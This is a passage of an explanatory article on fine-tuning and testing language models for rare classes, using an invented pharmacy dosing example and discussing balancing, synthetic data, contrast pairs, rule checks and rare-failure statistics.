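Precision is the fraction of flagged prompts that are really unsafe, and recall is the fraction of unsafe prompts that the filter flags. Chu and colleagues prefer the natural proportions because false alarms annoy users and cost money to handle. Their preference makes sense for a filter that receives mostly safe prompts. If 7.18% of prompts were unsafe, about 1 in 40 of the first filter's alarms would be false, compared with about 1 in 9 of the second's.

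A developer who cares most about dangerous misses might prefer the balanced version, which missed three fewer unsafe prompts. But differences of three or four prompts could easily be due to chance. The natural set was also seven times as large, so its model was trained on far more safe prompts and probably for many more steps. The comparison does suggest that a sevenfold increase in share made little difference when the number of unsafe prompts stayed the same. However, Llama Guard could already do much of the task before any fine-tuning, when it caught 56.4% of the unsafe prompts.

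Balancing looks better when it also adds rare examples. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and Mistral models on 100 to 2,000 examples to classify app updates and product reviews. Each training set had either equal numbers from every class or the proportions found in real data. In both tasks, the balanced sets led to a higher peak macro-F1 and steadier improvement as the sets grew. With real proportions, two Mistral models did worse on app updates than before fine-tuning until the set reached 2,000 examples. With balanced data, the smaller of the two beat its original score at 1,000.

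At any size, a balanced set contains more examples of the rare classes, so their number and their share of the data rise together. Macro-F1 also counts every class equally, which favours a model trained on balanced data. The result is a good reason to seek out rare cases when a developer can label only 1,000 examples, but it provides little evidence about whether repeating 30 existing cases would have the same effect.

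### When nobody can label the class

Oversampling and class weights require someone to identify the rare class. Some researchers hope to avoid this with methods that find a distinction in a language model's internal activations without using labels, but these methods can also struggle with imbalance. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several of these methods on sequences of computer commands, some of which were malicious. The unlabelled training data was 50%, 99% or 100% safe.

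The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen safe sequence higher than a malicious one. Guessing gives 0.5. With 99% or 100% safe data, only one method exceeded 0.75. It reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.67 with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. This method never used the unbalanced data, because the researchers had trained it on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

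Imbalance plausibly hurts one method that presents each example twice, once ending in "Yes" and once in "No". The method looks for a direction in the activations that gives the two versions confident, opposite scores. It first averages the activations of the "Yes" versions and the "No" versions separately, then subtracts each group's average from the versions in that group. If every example is safe, "Yes" is either always true or always false, so the subtraction should remove information about truth along with the difference between the two endings.

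The results on mathematics don't fully fit this explanation. When the training data contained only correct solutions, two of the methods did significantly worse than on balanced data. When it contained only incorrect ones, they did about as well or better. Canavan and colleagues suggest using a weak classifier to guess the labels and then rebalancing the data, but they did not test this. The approach would depend on the weak classifier detecting the rare class.

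### Spending a data budget where pretraining is weak

Wang and colleagues use their bound on the number of examples, given earlier, to motivate a different approach. Their method, PASS, selects training examples that favour the concepts pretraining supports least. It needs a reference set of correct answers for the tasks the model should learn.

PASS groups the reference examples into concepts by clustering their internal representations. For each concept, it also collects wrong answers, including some from the pretrained model. A candidate training example scores well if its representation is closer to the concept's correct answers than to the nearest group of wrong ones. PASS then looks at the pretrained model's own answers to decide how much each concept needs:

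$$A_\theta=\frac{e^{B_\theta}/\gamma_\theta}{\sum_{\theta'}e^{B_{\theta'}}/\gamma_{\theta'}}$$

$B_\theta$ estimates the prior barrier, which is higher when the model's answers resemble the wrong answers more than the right ones. $\gamma_\theta$, between 0 and 1, measures how close the model's answers are to the right ones. If the kidney rule had $B=2$ and $\gamma=0.2$ and the ordinary rule had $B=-1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the kidney rule would get about 99% of the weight.

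PASS adds examples one at a time, always choosing the one that most improves the total. Each further example for the same concept adds less, and PASS penalizes examples that support wrong answers or resemble those already chosen. This stops a heavily weighted concept from using up the whole budget.

Wang and colleagues selected 5,000 or 10,000 examples from a pool of about 301,000 and fine-tuned two models on them. They compared PASS with seven other ways of selecting data, including random choice. The scores are averages over five abilities, such as mathematics and truthfulness.

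| Selection | Mistral 7B, 5,000 | Mistral 7B, 10,000 | Qwen2.5 7B, 5,000 | Qwen2.5 7B, 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 49.3 | 50.4 | 61.7 | 65.6 |
| Best of the six other rivals | 50.6 | 50.9 | 64.6 | 64.1 |
| PASS, equal budget per ability | 51.1 | 51.5 | 64.5 | 65.0 |
| PASS | 51.5 | 51.8 | 64.8 | 65.6 |

PASS had the highest score in three settings and tied with random selection in the fourth. It gives a larger budget to abilities where pretraining is weak, but this raised its score by only 0.26 to 0.56 points over a version with an equal budget for each ability. Changing the strength of PASS's penalties moved the score for Mistral 7B by between −0.92 and +0.75 points, so the benefit of unequal budgets is smaller than the effect of some arbitrary choices of penalty strength. Most of the advantage over random selection for Mistral 7B seems to come from how PASS scores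 individual examples.

These averages also don't show whether the model improved on the concepts with the highest barriers, which is what the pharmacy would want to know. PASS depends on clustering, which might scatter the kidney patients as described earlier. It can select only examples already in the pool, so it would find the same 30 patients however much of the budget it assigned to the kidney rule.

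## Can new examples or written rules teach what the rare examples do not?

If a shortcut fits all 30 of the pharmacy's kidney patients, giving their notes more weight can't show the model that the shortcut is wrong. The pharmacy needs new information. It could have a language model write notes for invented kidney patients, train on pairs of notes that differ only in the clearance, or state the dosing rule outright.

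Synthetic notes are easy to produce, but they can introduce new shortcuts, and some of the reported gains probably come from longer training. Contrast pairs work against every shortcut based on the rest of the note, though a model may still fail to learn the rule from them. A check in ordinary software needs no training examples, but someone has to know the rule, and the program has to find the facts the rule depends on.

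### Synthetic examples of a rare class

In *MisSynth*, Poliakov and Shvai (2025) trained models to name the fallacy in arguments that misuse scientific articles. They gave GPT-5 excerpts from the articles and some real fallacies as examples, and GPT-5 wrote 901 new fallacies of nine kinds. The table shows LLaMA 2 13B's results on 454 real fallacies before and after training on synthetic data.

| Fallacy | Real test cases | Share of synthetic fallacies | F1 before | F1 after |
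| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impossible expectations | 6 | 8.4% | 0.000 | 0.632 |
| False dilemma | 19 | 11.2% | 0.148 | 0.812 |
| Fallacy of exclusion | 125 | 7.4% | 0.110 | 0.954 |
| False equivalence | 85 | 12.8% | 0.614 | 0.479 |
| Average of all nine | 454 | | 0.218 | 0.681 |

With only six test cases, an F1 of 0.632 means the model found all six and wrongly gave the same label to seven other arguments. That is a real improvement for a class the model had never identified, but more than half of the arguments it gave this label were false positives.

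Performance on false equivalence, the error of treating different things as the same, got worse. This fallacy made up a smaller share of the synthetic data than of the test data, but that can't fully explain the decline, because the fallacy of exclusion was even more underrepresented and performance on it improved the most.

The "before" scores come from a model with no fine-tuning on this task, so the gains include learning to do the task at all. Poliakov and Shvai used their 96 real development examples for validation and did not train a comparison model on them, so the study can't show whether the synthetic examples worked better than the few real ones would have.

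A control experiment with another model, Phi-4, shows that the content of the examples mattered. Poliakov and Shvai trained it on 299 intelligible examples, which raised F1 from 0.550 to 0.622. When they kept the labels but replaced the text with meaningless placeholder Latin, training lowered F1 from 0.550 to 0.512.

The loss barely reflected this difference. On real validation examples, it fell from 1.94 to 0.17 after training on placeholder text and to 0.15 after training on intelligible text. The placeholder text contained nothing about fallacies, so most of the reduction must have come from learning the form of the answer.

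Adding more synthetic data also eventually stopped helping. F1 reached 0.690 with 2,344 training examples and dropped to 0.647 with 2,984, although a difference this size between two runs could be due to chance.

### New content or longer training?

A larger training set usually means more training steps, which can help even if the set contains nothing new. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026), in *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?*, tested this with classifiers that assign patents for assistive devices to 64 overlapping categories. Their smallest training set had 165 real patents, with two or three examples for 58 of the categories. Six open language models each generated 22,000 to 28,000 synthetic texts to add to it.

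The table shows results for a classifier called BERT-for-Patents. Micro-F1 pools the decisions for all categories, so common categories affect it more than they affect macro-F1.

| Training data | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 165 real patents | 0.120 | 0.021 |
| The same patents, copied to match the size of the enlarged set | 0.678 | 0.423 |
| Real patents and the best synthetic texts | 0.702 | 0.475 |

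Copying accounts for almost all of the improvement in micro-F1, probably because the first classifier had barely trained. With batches of 16, ten passes over 165 patents take about 110 steps, whereas a single pass over 25,000 texts takes more than 1,500. A developer who compared only the first and last rows would greatly overestimate the benefit of the synthetic text.

New content helped a second classifier, ModernBERT, more. It scored 0.354 with copies and 0.622 with synthetic text. Rewording the real patents also helped ModernBERT, which scored 0.505 with about 16,500 reworded versions. BERT-for-Patents scored 0.673 with reworded versions, about the same as with plain copies.

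Real examples were still needed. When Yousefiramandi and Cooney held the total size constant, BERT-for-Patents scored highest, at 0.704, with about 20% to 30% real text, compared with 0.290 on synthetic text alone.

When real examples are scarce, developers can be misled by judging synthetic data on its fidelity (how closely it resembles real data), as they often do. With 165 real patents, less realistic synthetic texts were associated with larger gains (dissimilarity and improvement had a correlation of 0.95), but the method that produced them also generated 50 to 70 times as much text as paraphrasing did. With 1,409 real patents, quantity was no longer the bottleneck, and the correlation reversed to −0.73.

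The pharmacy's data look more like the full set of 9,566 patents, in which some categories had thousands of examples and others only two. Adding paraphrases to the full set raised micro-F1 only from 0.876 to 0.883, but raised macro-F1 from 0.646 to 0.702. Rare categories also tended to gain more than common ones. This is encouraging for rare classes, but the experiment at this size had no comparison with copied patents, so longer training could again explain some of the gain.

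### Shortcuts in generated text

A language model that is told which category to write an example for may leave clues to that category in the text. In the patent study, the prompts named the categories. When Yousefiramandi and Cooney removed the names from the instructions, micro-F1 for BERT-for-Patents fell from 0.693 to 0.593. When they instead masked the names in both the training and the test texts, the score fell from 0.702 to 0.654.

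They conclude that category names don't explain most of the gain over the 165 patents alone. But both lower scores fall short of the 0.678 from copied patents, so the small advantage over copying may depend on the names. Masking is also a harsh test, because a real patent for a cochlear implant would normally contain those words.

A model can also use writing style as a clue. Suppose the pharmacy generates 1,000 notes for kidney patients and none for anyone else. Every synthetic note then calls for half the usual dose, while 99.7% of the real ones call for the full dose. The model could learn to halve the dose whenever a note reads like generated text, which would produce excellent training results without helping real patients.

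Generated medical text can be easy to recognise. In *Reproducible Synthetic Clinical Letters for Seizure Frequency Information Extraction*, Gan, Barlow and colleagues (2026) asked two neurologists to tell 30 real clinic letters from 30 synthetic ones. Both identified every real letter. One mistook a single synthetic letter for a real one, and the other mistook seven.

The neurologists found the synthetic letters too orderly and too comprehensive, and noticed that "per" appeared often. The labels in the study also use that word, as in "4 to 5 per month". A model might therefore learn to rely on "per" and do worse when a doctor writes "once a week", although the study did not test this.

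Gan and colleagues generated letters for every class, so writing style did not identify any one class. People labelled short descriptions of seizure frequency and turned them into templates. GPT-5 then worked the filled-in descriptions into ten base letters, so each letter's correct label was known from the start. Generating all 15,099 letters cost about £300. Models trained only on synthetic letters then had to find the seizure frequency in 300 real ones. The table shows results for MedGemma-4B, a small medical model.

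| Training letters | Answer format | Micro-F1 on real letters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,481 real | Seizures per month | 0.743 |
| 1,797 synthetic | Seizures per month | 0.678 |
| 1,797 synthetic | Explanation, structured label and quotation | 0.750 |
| 15,000 synthetic | Explanation, structured label and quotation | 0.787 |

With the same answer format, the real letters were clearly better. With more informative answers, a similar number of synthetic letters did about as well as the real ones, and 15,000 did clearly better. Synthetic letters may therefore be a worthwhile substitute when privacy rules prevent hospitals from sharing real ones.

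The rarest classes remained a problem. In one detailed breakdown, Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 of zero on letters reporting exactly one seizure a week and on those reporting exactly one every six months. This is weak evidence, because the test included only four letters of the first kind and two of the second. A model that gets a quarter of such cases right would still miss all four weekly ones about a third of the time.

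Checking synthetic data can also remove the examples a developer most needs. Gan and colleagues kept a letter only if GPT-5 could read it and recover the intended label. This catches some mistakes, but it discarded nearly 10% of one pool of 1,924 candidates, and complex cases were overrepresented among the discarded letters. Giving GPT-5 worked explanations for complex cases reduced the number discarded after two rounds of checking from 190 to 150. At the pharmacy, a similar filter might remove notes in which the clearance is hard to find, leaving only the easy kidney cases.

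### Turning numbers into text

A language model may have learned what a measurement means even if its fine-tuning data contain few dangerous values. Hayat and colleagues tried to use this knowledge by turning table rows into sentences that described a machine's air temperature in kelvin, speed in revolutions per minute and tool wear in minutes. They then fine-tuned DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters, to classify the descriptions.

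They also balanced the classes by rewording the rare examples, using synonyms and translation into German and back. Rewording a kidney patient's note might weaken a shortcut based on exact phrases, but it adds no new patients or clearances.

| Rare class | Best conventional model, F1 | DistilBERT, F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine failures | 71.34% | 78.76% |
| At-risk students | 53.75% | 65.87% |
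| Semiconductor failures | 30.99% | 32.00% |

Descriptions improved F1 on the rare classes by 7.23 points over plain lists of names and values. But the gain on semiconductor failures was negligible, and overall accuracy on that task was only 67.09%. The semiconductor data consist of 590 measurements, and Hayat and colleagues suggest that technical fields with abstract features need tailored descriptions.

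Some of the published scores are inconsistent. With 14 good semiconductors for every failure, a model with 67.09% accuracy could reach an F1 of at most about 29% on failures, not the published 32%. For the machines, the accuracy and F1 of the best conventional model imply that at least 2.8% of the test records were failures, but DistilBERT's imply at most 2.1%. The two models' scores can't have come from the same test set, so the reported advantage is uncertain.

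The pharmacy's notes are already text, but a program could add "severely reduced kidney function" next to a clearance of 22. That phrase may be more closely connected to dose reductions in the model's pretraining than the number is. But to add the phrase, the program has to compare the clearance with a threshold, and that comparison is already half of the dosing rule.

### Training on contrast pairs

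A contrast pair makes the clearance the only possible reason for a different dose:

| Note | Correct dose |
| --- | --- |
| Renal patient. Syrup for muscle spasm, usual dose 10 ml twice a day. Clearance 22. | 5 ml |
| Renal patient. Syrup for muscle spasm, usual dose 10 ml twice a day. Clearance 58. | 10 ml |

A model that ignores the clearance has to treat both notes the same way, so it can't get both doses right, whether it relies on "Renal patient", the medicine or the style of the note. Whoever writes the pair needs to know the rule but not which shortcut the model has learned.

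The regression from the previous section can be used to estimate roughly how many pairs are needed. The training data starts with 30 kidney patients, all with "Renal patient" in their notes, and 9,970 ordinary patients whose notes lack the phrase. The penalties are again 100 on the clearance and 10 on the phrase. The pharmacy then adds edited copies of some notes, changing only the clearance and the dose. A prediction above 0.5 means half the dose.

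| Added notes | Kidney patient, with phrase | Kidney patient, no phrase | Healthy patient, with phrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| 30 kidney notes with a higher clearance | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| The same, plus 30 ordinary notes with a lower clearance | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 300 of each kind | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.02 |

After the first 30 edited notes, the model no longer halves a healthy patient's dose because the note contains the phrase. But kidney patients whose notes lack the phrase still get the full dose, even after the pharmacy adds 30 edits in the other direction. With 300 edits in each direction, all three patients get the right dose. These numbers depend on the invented penalties, but they illustrate why pairs should run in both directions and why a small number may not be enough.

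The values in the pairs also need to vary. If every low clearance were 22 and every high one 58, the model could learn to recognise just those two numbers. Pairs such as 29 and 31 teach it where the threshold lies, and pairs such as 75 and 42 teach it that a lower clearance doesn't always call for a lower dose.

Petrov (2025), in *From Superficial Patterns to Semantic Understanding*, found that training on contrast cases can help a lot. He trained ELECTRA-small, a 14-million-parameter model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A program then produced 14,363 examples with small edits that changed the correct answer. Petrov used 20% of these for further training and the rest for testing.

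| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary examples | 89.8% | 89.3% |
| Contrast cases | 74.9% | 90.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the first 1,500 or so contrast cases, and performance on ordinary examples barely dropped. However, the same program made the training and test edits, so the model may partly have learned how that program edits sentences. Petrov also didn't compare the result with further training on the same number of ordinary examples.

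Some of the contrast cases may have had wrong labels. In one example, friends are hiking up a rocky mountain trail, and the edited sentence says people are hiking on a forest trail. The pair is labeled a contradiction, but a mountain trail can run through a forest. As with the patched code, wrong labels do extra damage when two examples are nearly identical.

Much larger language models can fail on near-identical pairs too. The vulnerability detector described earlier still flagged most patched functions after training on thousands of flawed and patched versions. The pairs removed the shortcut that separated flawed code from unrelated code, and the model learned little to replace it. Contrast pairs are more likely to work at the pharmacy, because comparing a clearance with 30 is much simpler than finding a security flaw.

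A program could write the pharmacy's pairs with almost no effort because both the edit and the correct dose follow from a formula. A rule that calls for judgement would need an expert for each pair, and at two minutes a pair, 300 pairs would take ten hours.

### Putting the written rule into training

The pharmacy could also add the sentence "If the clearance is below 30, halve the dose" to its training data. A model trained on it may learn to repeat the sentence without applying it to a patient's note, so the training has to connect the rule with cases.

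OpenAI's deliberative alignment method, introduced in December 2024, trains models to apply written safety policies to individual prompts. A model first answers prompts with the relevant policy in its context and writes out how the policy applies. Another model grades the results. OpenAI then fine-tunes on the best reasoning and answers with the policy removed from the prompt, so the model has to supply the rule itself. Reinforcement learning follows, using a grader that has access to the policy. OpenAI reported that the trained models resisted harmful requests better and refused fewer harmless ones. The models were large reasoning systems, and the policies were much broader than a dosing rule, so the result may not carry over to a small model at a pharmacy.

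A simpler version would put the reasoning into all 10,000 pharmacy answers. An ordinary answer might begin "Clearance 75, not below 30, so the usual dose", and a kidney patient's might begin "Clearance 22, below 30, so half the usual dose". Every example would then train the model to find the clearance and compare it with 30. In the original data, only the 30 answers with halved doses depend on that comparison.

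This doesn't remove the imbalance completely. The word "not" would be correct in 99.7% of the answers, so the model could learn to write it regardless of the clearance. But the model would have just written the clearance, and a pretrained model may well be able to tell that 22 is below 30. The method should therefore work best when the model can already make the comparison but doesn't use it when choosing a dose.

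Experiments so far give mixed support for training on explanations. Gan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,797 synthetic letters. Its micro-F1 was 0.691 when it answered with a number of seizures per month, 0.758 when it answered with a structured label such as "4 to 5 per month", and 0.755 when it also wrote an explanation and quoted its evidence. For MedGemma-4B, adding the explanation and quotation raised micro-F1 from 0.729 to 0.750. The structured label helped both models, but explanations helped little or not at all.

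Explanations make errors easier to find, because a pharmacist can see whether the model misread the clearance or misapplied the rule. They also make answers longer and slower to produce. A patient shouldn't receive the reasoning, so the pharmacy would have to remove it from the printed instruction.

### Keeping the rule outside the model

The most direct remedy is to have ordinary software apply the rule. Before the pharmacy prints an instruction, a program could read the clearance, the usual dose and the dose the model wrote, and block the instruction if the clearance is below 30 and the written dose isn't half the usual one. This check works equally well whether the training data includes 30 kidney patients or none.

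Many rules have more conditions than this one, and the facts they depend on are harder to find. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) describes GUARDEN, a system that checks photographs and other images against real regulations. GUARDEN uses a language model to break each rule into simple statements joined by "and", "or" and "not". A statement might be that an object is present, is in a certain state or has some relation to another object.

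For each image, a model that handles both images and text picks out the objects and relations to look for. Other tools locate the objects, read any text and estimate distances. A program then combines the results according to the rule. The researchers compared GUARDEN with five other methods and with putting the rule in the prompt. All of them used the same 26-billion-parameter model, Gemma 4. The table gives F1 for finding violations.

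| Rules | Rule in the prompt | Best of the five other methods | GUARDEN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US food safety code | 45.4 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| New York building code | 78.6 | 84.2 | 86.4 |
| Meta's content standards | 26.6 | 59.5 | 69.0 |
| UK advertising code | 57.1 | 57.4 | 74.9 |

On average, GUARDEN scored 26.8 points higher than the same model with the rule in its prompt. Access to the rule was not enough, as the study of banking and healthcare software also found. But GUARDEN also has specialised vision tools that the prompted model lacks, so the gap doesn't isolate the benefit of splitting up the rule. In food safety, GUARDEN's lead over the next-best method was smaller than the variation between its own runs.

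F1 alone also doesn't show which method misses fewer violations, which matters for dangerous cases. ETA, one of the other methods, found 95.8% of building violations and 73.4% of advertising violations, compared with 92.9% and 69.8% for GUARDEN. GUARDEN had a higher F1 in both areas because it raised fewer false alarms. A developer who cares most about missed violations might prefer ETA in those areas.

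An explicit rule can therefore still give wrong answers if it is applied to wrong facts. Kim and colleagues found the same two kinds of mistake in much larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which sometimes combined a rule's conditions incorrectly and sometimes misjudged what was in the image. Running the rule as code prevents mistakes in combining the conditions if the rule is translated correctly, but it doesn't prevent mistakes about the image. A translation error would affect every case the rule covers.

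GUARDEN uses several models and tools for each image, so it is slower and more expensive than a single prediction. But when a regulation changes, GUARDEN's developers can translate the new version without collecting examples or retraining the model.

The pharmacy's check would take almost no work if its records store the clearance as a number. If the number appears only in free text, the program has to extract it, and using a language model for this could bring back the original problem. For example, a model trained mostly on one clinic's notes might misread a rare abbreviation for clearance. When the program can't find a value, it should hold the prescription for a pharmacist, because treating a missing value as normal would let the double dose through.

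Someone also has to write the rule correctly. For baclofen, a single cut-off at 30 would miss the smaller dose reductions that doctors have proposed for milder kidney disease. The pharmacy can also use a reliable program to find kidney patients in old records and to generate contrast pairs. None of this helps with a dangerous class that nobody at the pharmacy has thought of.

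## How should a rare class be tested?

Overall accuracy can't show whether the pharmacy's model has learned the kidney rule, because kidney patients are too rare to affect the score. The pharmacy needs a separate test with several hundred kidney patients, and it has to grade the dose separately from the wording. It also needs contrast pairs, because a model that relies on a shortcut can pass all the other tests.

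### Why an overall score hides the fault

Suppose the pharmacy tests its model on 1,000 new notes chosen at random. On average, three of them will be for kidney patients. A model that gives everyone the usual dose gets those three wrong and the other 997 right, so it scores 99.7%. If the test happens to include no kidney patients, the same model scores 100%.

Scoring each class separately makes the fault visible. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, defines recall for a class as the fraction of its cases that the model gets right, and macro recall as the plain average over classes:

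$$R_c=\frac{k_c}{n_c},\qquad R_{\text{macro}}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}R_c$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of test cases in class $c$, $k_c$ is the number the model gets right, and $C$ is the number of classes. The pharmacy's model has a recall of 100% on ordinary patients and 0% on kidney patients, so its macro recall is 50%. A model that halved everyone's dose would also get 50%.

Changing the mix of classes in the test set doesn't systematically change macro recall, but it does change precision and macro-F1. Opitz also notes that papers use "macro-F1" for two different formulas, whose results can differ by as much as 0.5.

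Recall is only as reliable as the test's definition of a correct answer. If the pharmacy scored each ten-token instruction by the fraction of tokens that match the correct one, a model that doubled the dose for every kidney patient would still score 90% on that class. Even if a wrong dose counts as a wrong answer, recall can miss a shortcut. If every kidney patient in the test comes from the clinic that writes "Renal patient", a model that relies on that phrase scores 100% on both classes.

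### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the model makes no mistakes on 30 kidney patients. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of a clean result on $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that probability drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table gives the bound for several test sizes and the number of random notes the pharmacy would have to search to find that many kidney patients.

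| Kidney patients tested, no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as | Random notes to search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 33,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 333,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000,000 |

A model that gives a double dose to nearly one in ten kidney patients could therefore pass a test on 30 of them. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how often a language model that sometimes behaves harmfully would show no failures in testing. A model that fails once in 1,000 cases would get through 520 cases without a failure 59.4% of the time, and through 2,100 cases 12.2% of the time.

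Drug regulators face the same problem with side effects that no patient in a trial had. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance relies on the rule of three in such cases, and the rule also works for subgroups such as an age group. The sample size is then the number of cases in the subgroup. A pharmacy that tested 10,000 notes, 30 of them for kidney patients, would have to use 30 as the sample size for kidney patients.

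The most common formula for error bars fails here because it gives an error of zero when every answer is right. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small tests with known true scores. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also found that Wilson intervals did well on right-or-wrong scores. For 30 correct answers out of 30, the Wilson interval for the failure rate runs from 0 to 11.4%.

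All of these calculations assume independent cases. If the pharmacy takes 30 kidney patients and rewords each note ten times, it has 300 notes but much less than 300 notes' worth of evidence. Kaur uses a standard correction for this:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of versions of each note and $\rho$ measures how strongly the results for those versions agree. With $\rho=0.1$, the 300 notes give about as much information as 158 independent notes, and with $\rho=0.5$, they give about as much as 55. A test with no failures gives no information about $\rho$, so the pharmacy would have to assume a value. Kaur treats the corrected number as a rough guide, not as a true sample size.

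Showing that a remedy helped takes even more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, the pharmacy would need about 3,700 kidney patients for each model. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) typically saw no failures in 2,000 samples from a model either before or after fine-tuning, so they couldn't tell whether the fine-tuning had helped.

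### Why most alarms for a rare class are false

The pharmacy might also use a second model to pick out kidney patients from free-text notes, so that a pharmacist can check their doses. Suppose this detector flags 95% of kidney patients and 1% of everyone else. Its precision, the fraction of its alarms that are right, is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}=\frac{0.003\times0.95}{0.003\times0.95+0.997\times0.01}\approx 22\%$$

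where $\pi$ is the share of kidney patients, $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the false alarm rate. In 100,000 notes, the detector would flag 285 of the 300 kidney patients and 997 other patients.

The same detector would have a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.97 in a test with equal numbers of both classes, but its F1 on the natural mix is 0.36. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) warns that precision is especially unstable for a rare class. For example, if the detector's false alarm rate on the natural mix were 2% instead of 1%, only one alarm in eight would be right.

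A precision of 22% may be acceptable, because the pharmacist would read 1,282 notes instead of 100,000 and still see 95% of the kidney patients. The larger worry is the 15 patients the detector misses.

The same arithmetic affects tests in which a language model judges the answers. Suppose the judge catches 90% of wrong answers but also rejects 1% of right ones. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, the judge will report about 1.1%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) treats the reported rate as a noisy version of the true rate, and uses a small calibration set to adjust the pass mark. The pharmacy can avoid the judge's errors by having a program compare the doses instead.

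### Using contrast pairs as a test

The previous section used contrast pairs for training, but researchers first proposed them for testing. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, made small edits to test examples from ten datasets, usually in ways that changed the right answer. Models did worse on the edited examples, by up to 25% on some datasets. The work took fairly little time, about one person-week per 1,000 examples for many of the datasets.

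A model passes a pair only if it gets both answers right. For the pharmacy, it has to halve the dose in the note with the low clearance and leave it alone in the other. Over $N$ pairs, the score is

$$\text{pair score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\left[\text{both doses in pair } i \text{ are right}\right]$$

The share of pairs in which a model classifies both examples correctly can't be higher than its recall on either half of the pairs, so a model can't make up for failures on one class with successes on the other. The vulnerability detector described earlier had an F1 of 72.7% although it flagged 94.4% of patched functions as vulnerable. If each flawed function were paired with its patched version, the detector could classify both correctly in at most 5.6% of the pairs.

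In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) found a similar pattern in medicine. They gave 15 language models clinical notes in English, Chinese and Japanese and asked whether each note contained a medical error. Every note with an error had a counterpart that differed by one sentence, but the models saw the notes one at a time. A model that always answers "error" on such a test gets an F1 of two-thirds and a pair score of zero.

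Unbiased guessing would pass 25% of pairs, and 13 of the 15 models scored below that, although their F1 scores looked moderate. The models with the highest F1 typically had the lowest pair scores. Some models reported too many errors in one language and too few in another. None of the models was fine-tuned for the task, so the results don't show the effect of rarity in fine-tuning data.

A model that scores below 25% may still have some ability, because a strong bias can lower the score. Guessing "error" 90% of the time, for example, would pass just 9% of pairs. It helps to also count the pairs in which both answers are wrong. A model that ignores the difference between the notes gets both right about as often as it gets both wrong, whatever its bias, so an excess of pairs with both answers right is evidence of some ability.

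Zhang and Beheshti also checked which sentence each model cited as evidence. When a model reported errors in both notes of a pair, though only one contained an error, it had usually cited the erroneous sentence in that note. It had found the relevant place but couldn't tell the wrong version from the right one. The pharmacy's model could fail similarly by quoting the clearance correctly and then writing the wrong dose.

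Contrast pairs need a companion test that changes the wording but keeps the same right answer. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) mentions sets of paraphrases for this purpose. Chang and colleagues included 100 correct readbacks with filler words and 100 with unusual number formats, so a model that rejected every unfamiliar wording would score lower. The pharmacy could write the same clearance as "CrCl 22", "clearance 22 ml/min" and "clearance of twenty-two".

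Even a perfect score would not prove that the model has learned the rule. Gardner and colleagues stress that contrast sets can reveal a fault but can't rule one out, because nobody can test every nearby case. They also advise against training on pairs made the same way as the test pairs. If the pharmacy trains on pairs from one program, it should write its test pairs by another method and start from notes the model hasn't seen.

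Someone should also read the failures. Petrov sorted 20 of his model's errors by hand before training on contrast cases and 20 afterwards. The number he judged ambiguous rose from two to six, which suggests that some of the remaining failures came from faults in the test.

### A test plan for the pharmacy

The pharmacy could build its test from three sets of notes, none of which it used for training:

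- 1,000 notes chosen at random from recent work.
- 300 kidney patients that a program finds by searching recent notes for a clearance below 30.
- 300 contrast pairs, each in three wordings. In half of the pairs both notes contain "Renal patient", and in the other half neither does. The clearances vary, and some are close to 30.

A program marks each answer separately for form and for the dosing rule. The form is correct if the instruction has a verb, a dose, a route, a frequency and the reason for treatment, in the house style. The answer follows the rule if the dose matches the formula.

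The table shows invented results for three models. One gives everyone the usual dose, one halves the dose whenever a note contains "Renal patient", and one was trained further on contrast pairs. As before, all real kidney patients come from the clinic that uses that phrase. Unless stated otherwise, the rows on single notes and pairs use the first wording.

| Measure | Usual dose for all | Relies on the phrase | Trained on pairs |
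| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Form right, all notes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose right, random notes | 99.7% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Dose right, real kidney patients | 0% | 100% | 98% |
| Dose right, low-clearance notes in pairs | 0% | 50% | 95% |
| Dose right, higher-clearance notes in pairs | 100% | 50% | 97% |
| Both doses right | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| Both doses right in all three wordings | 0% | 0% | 85% |

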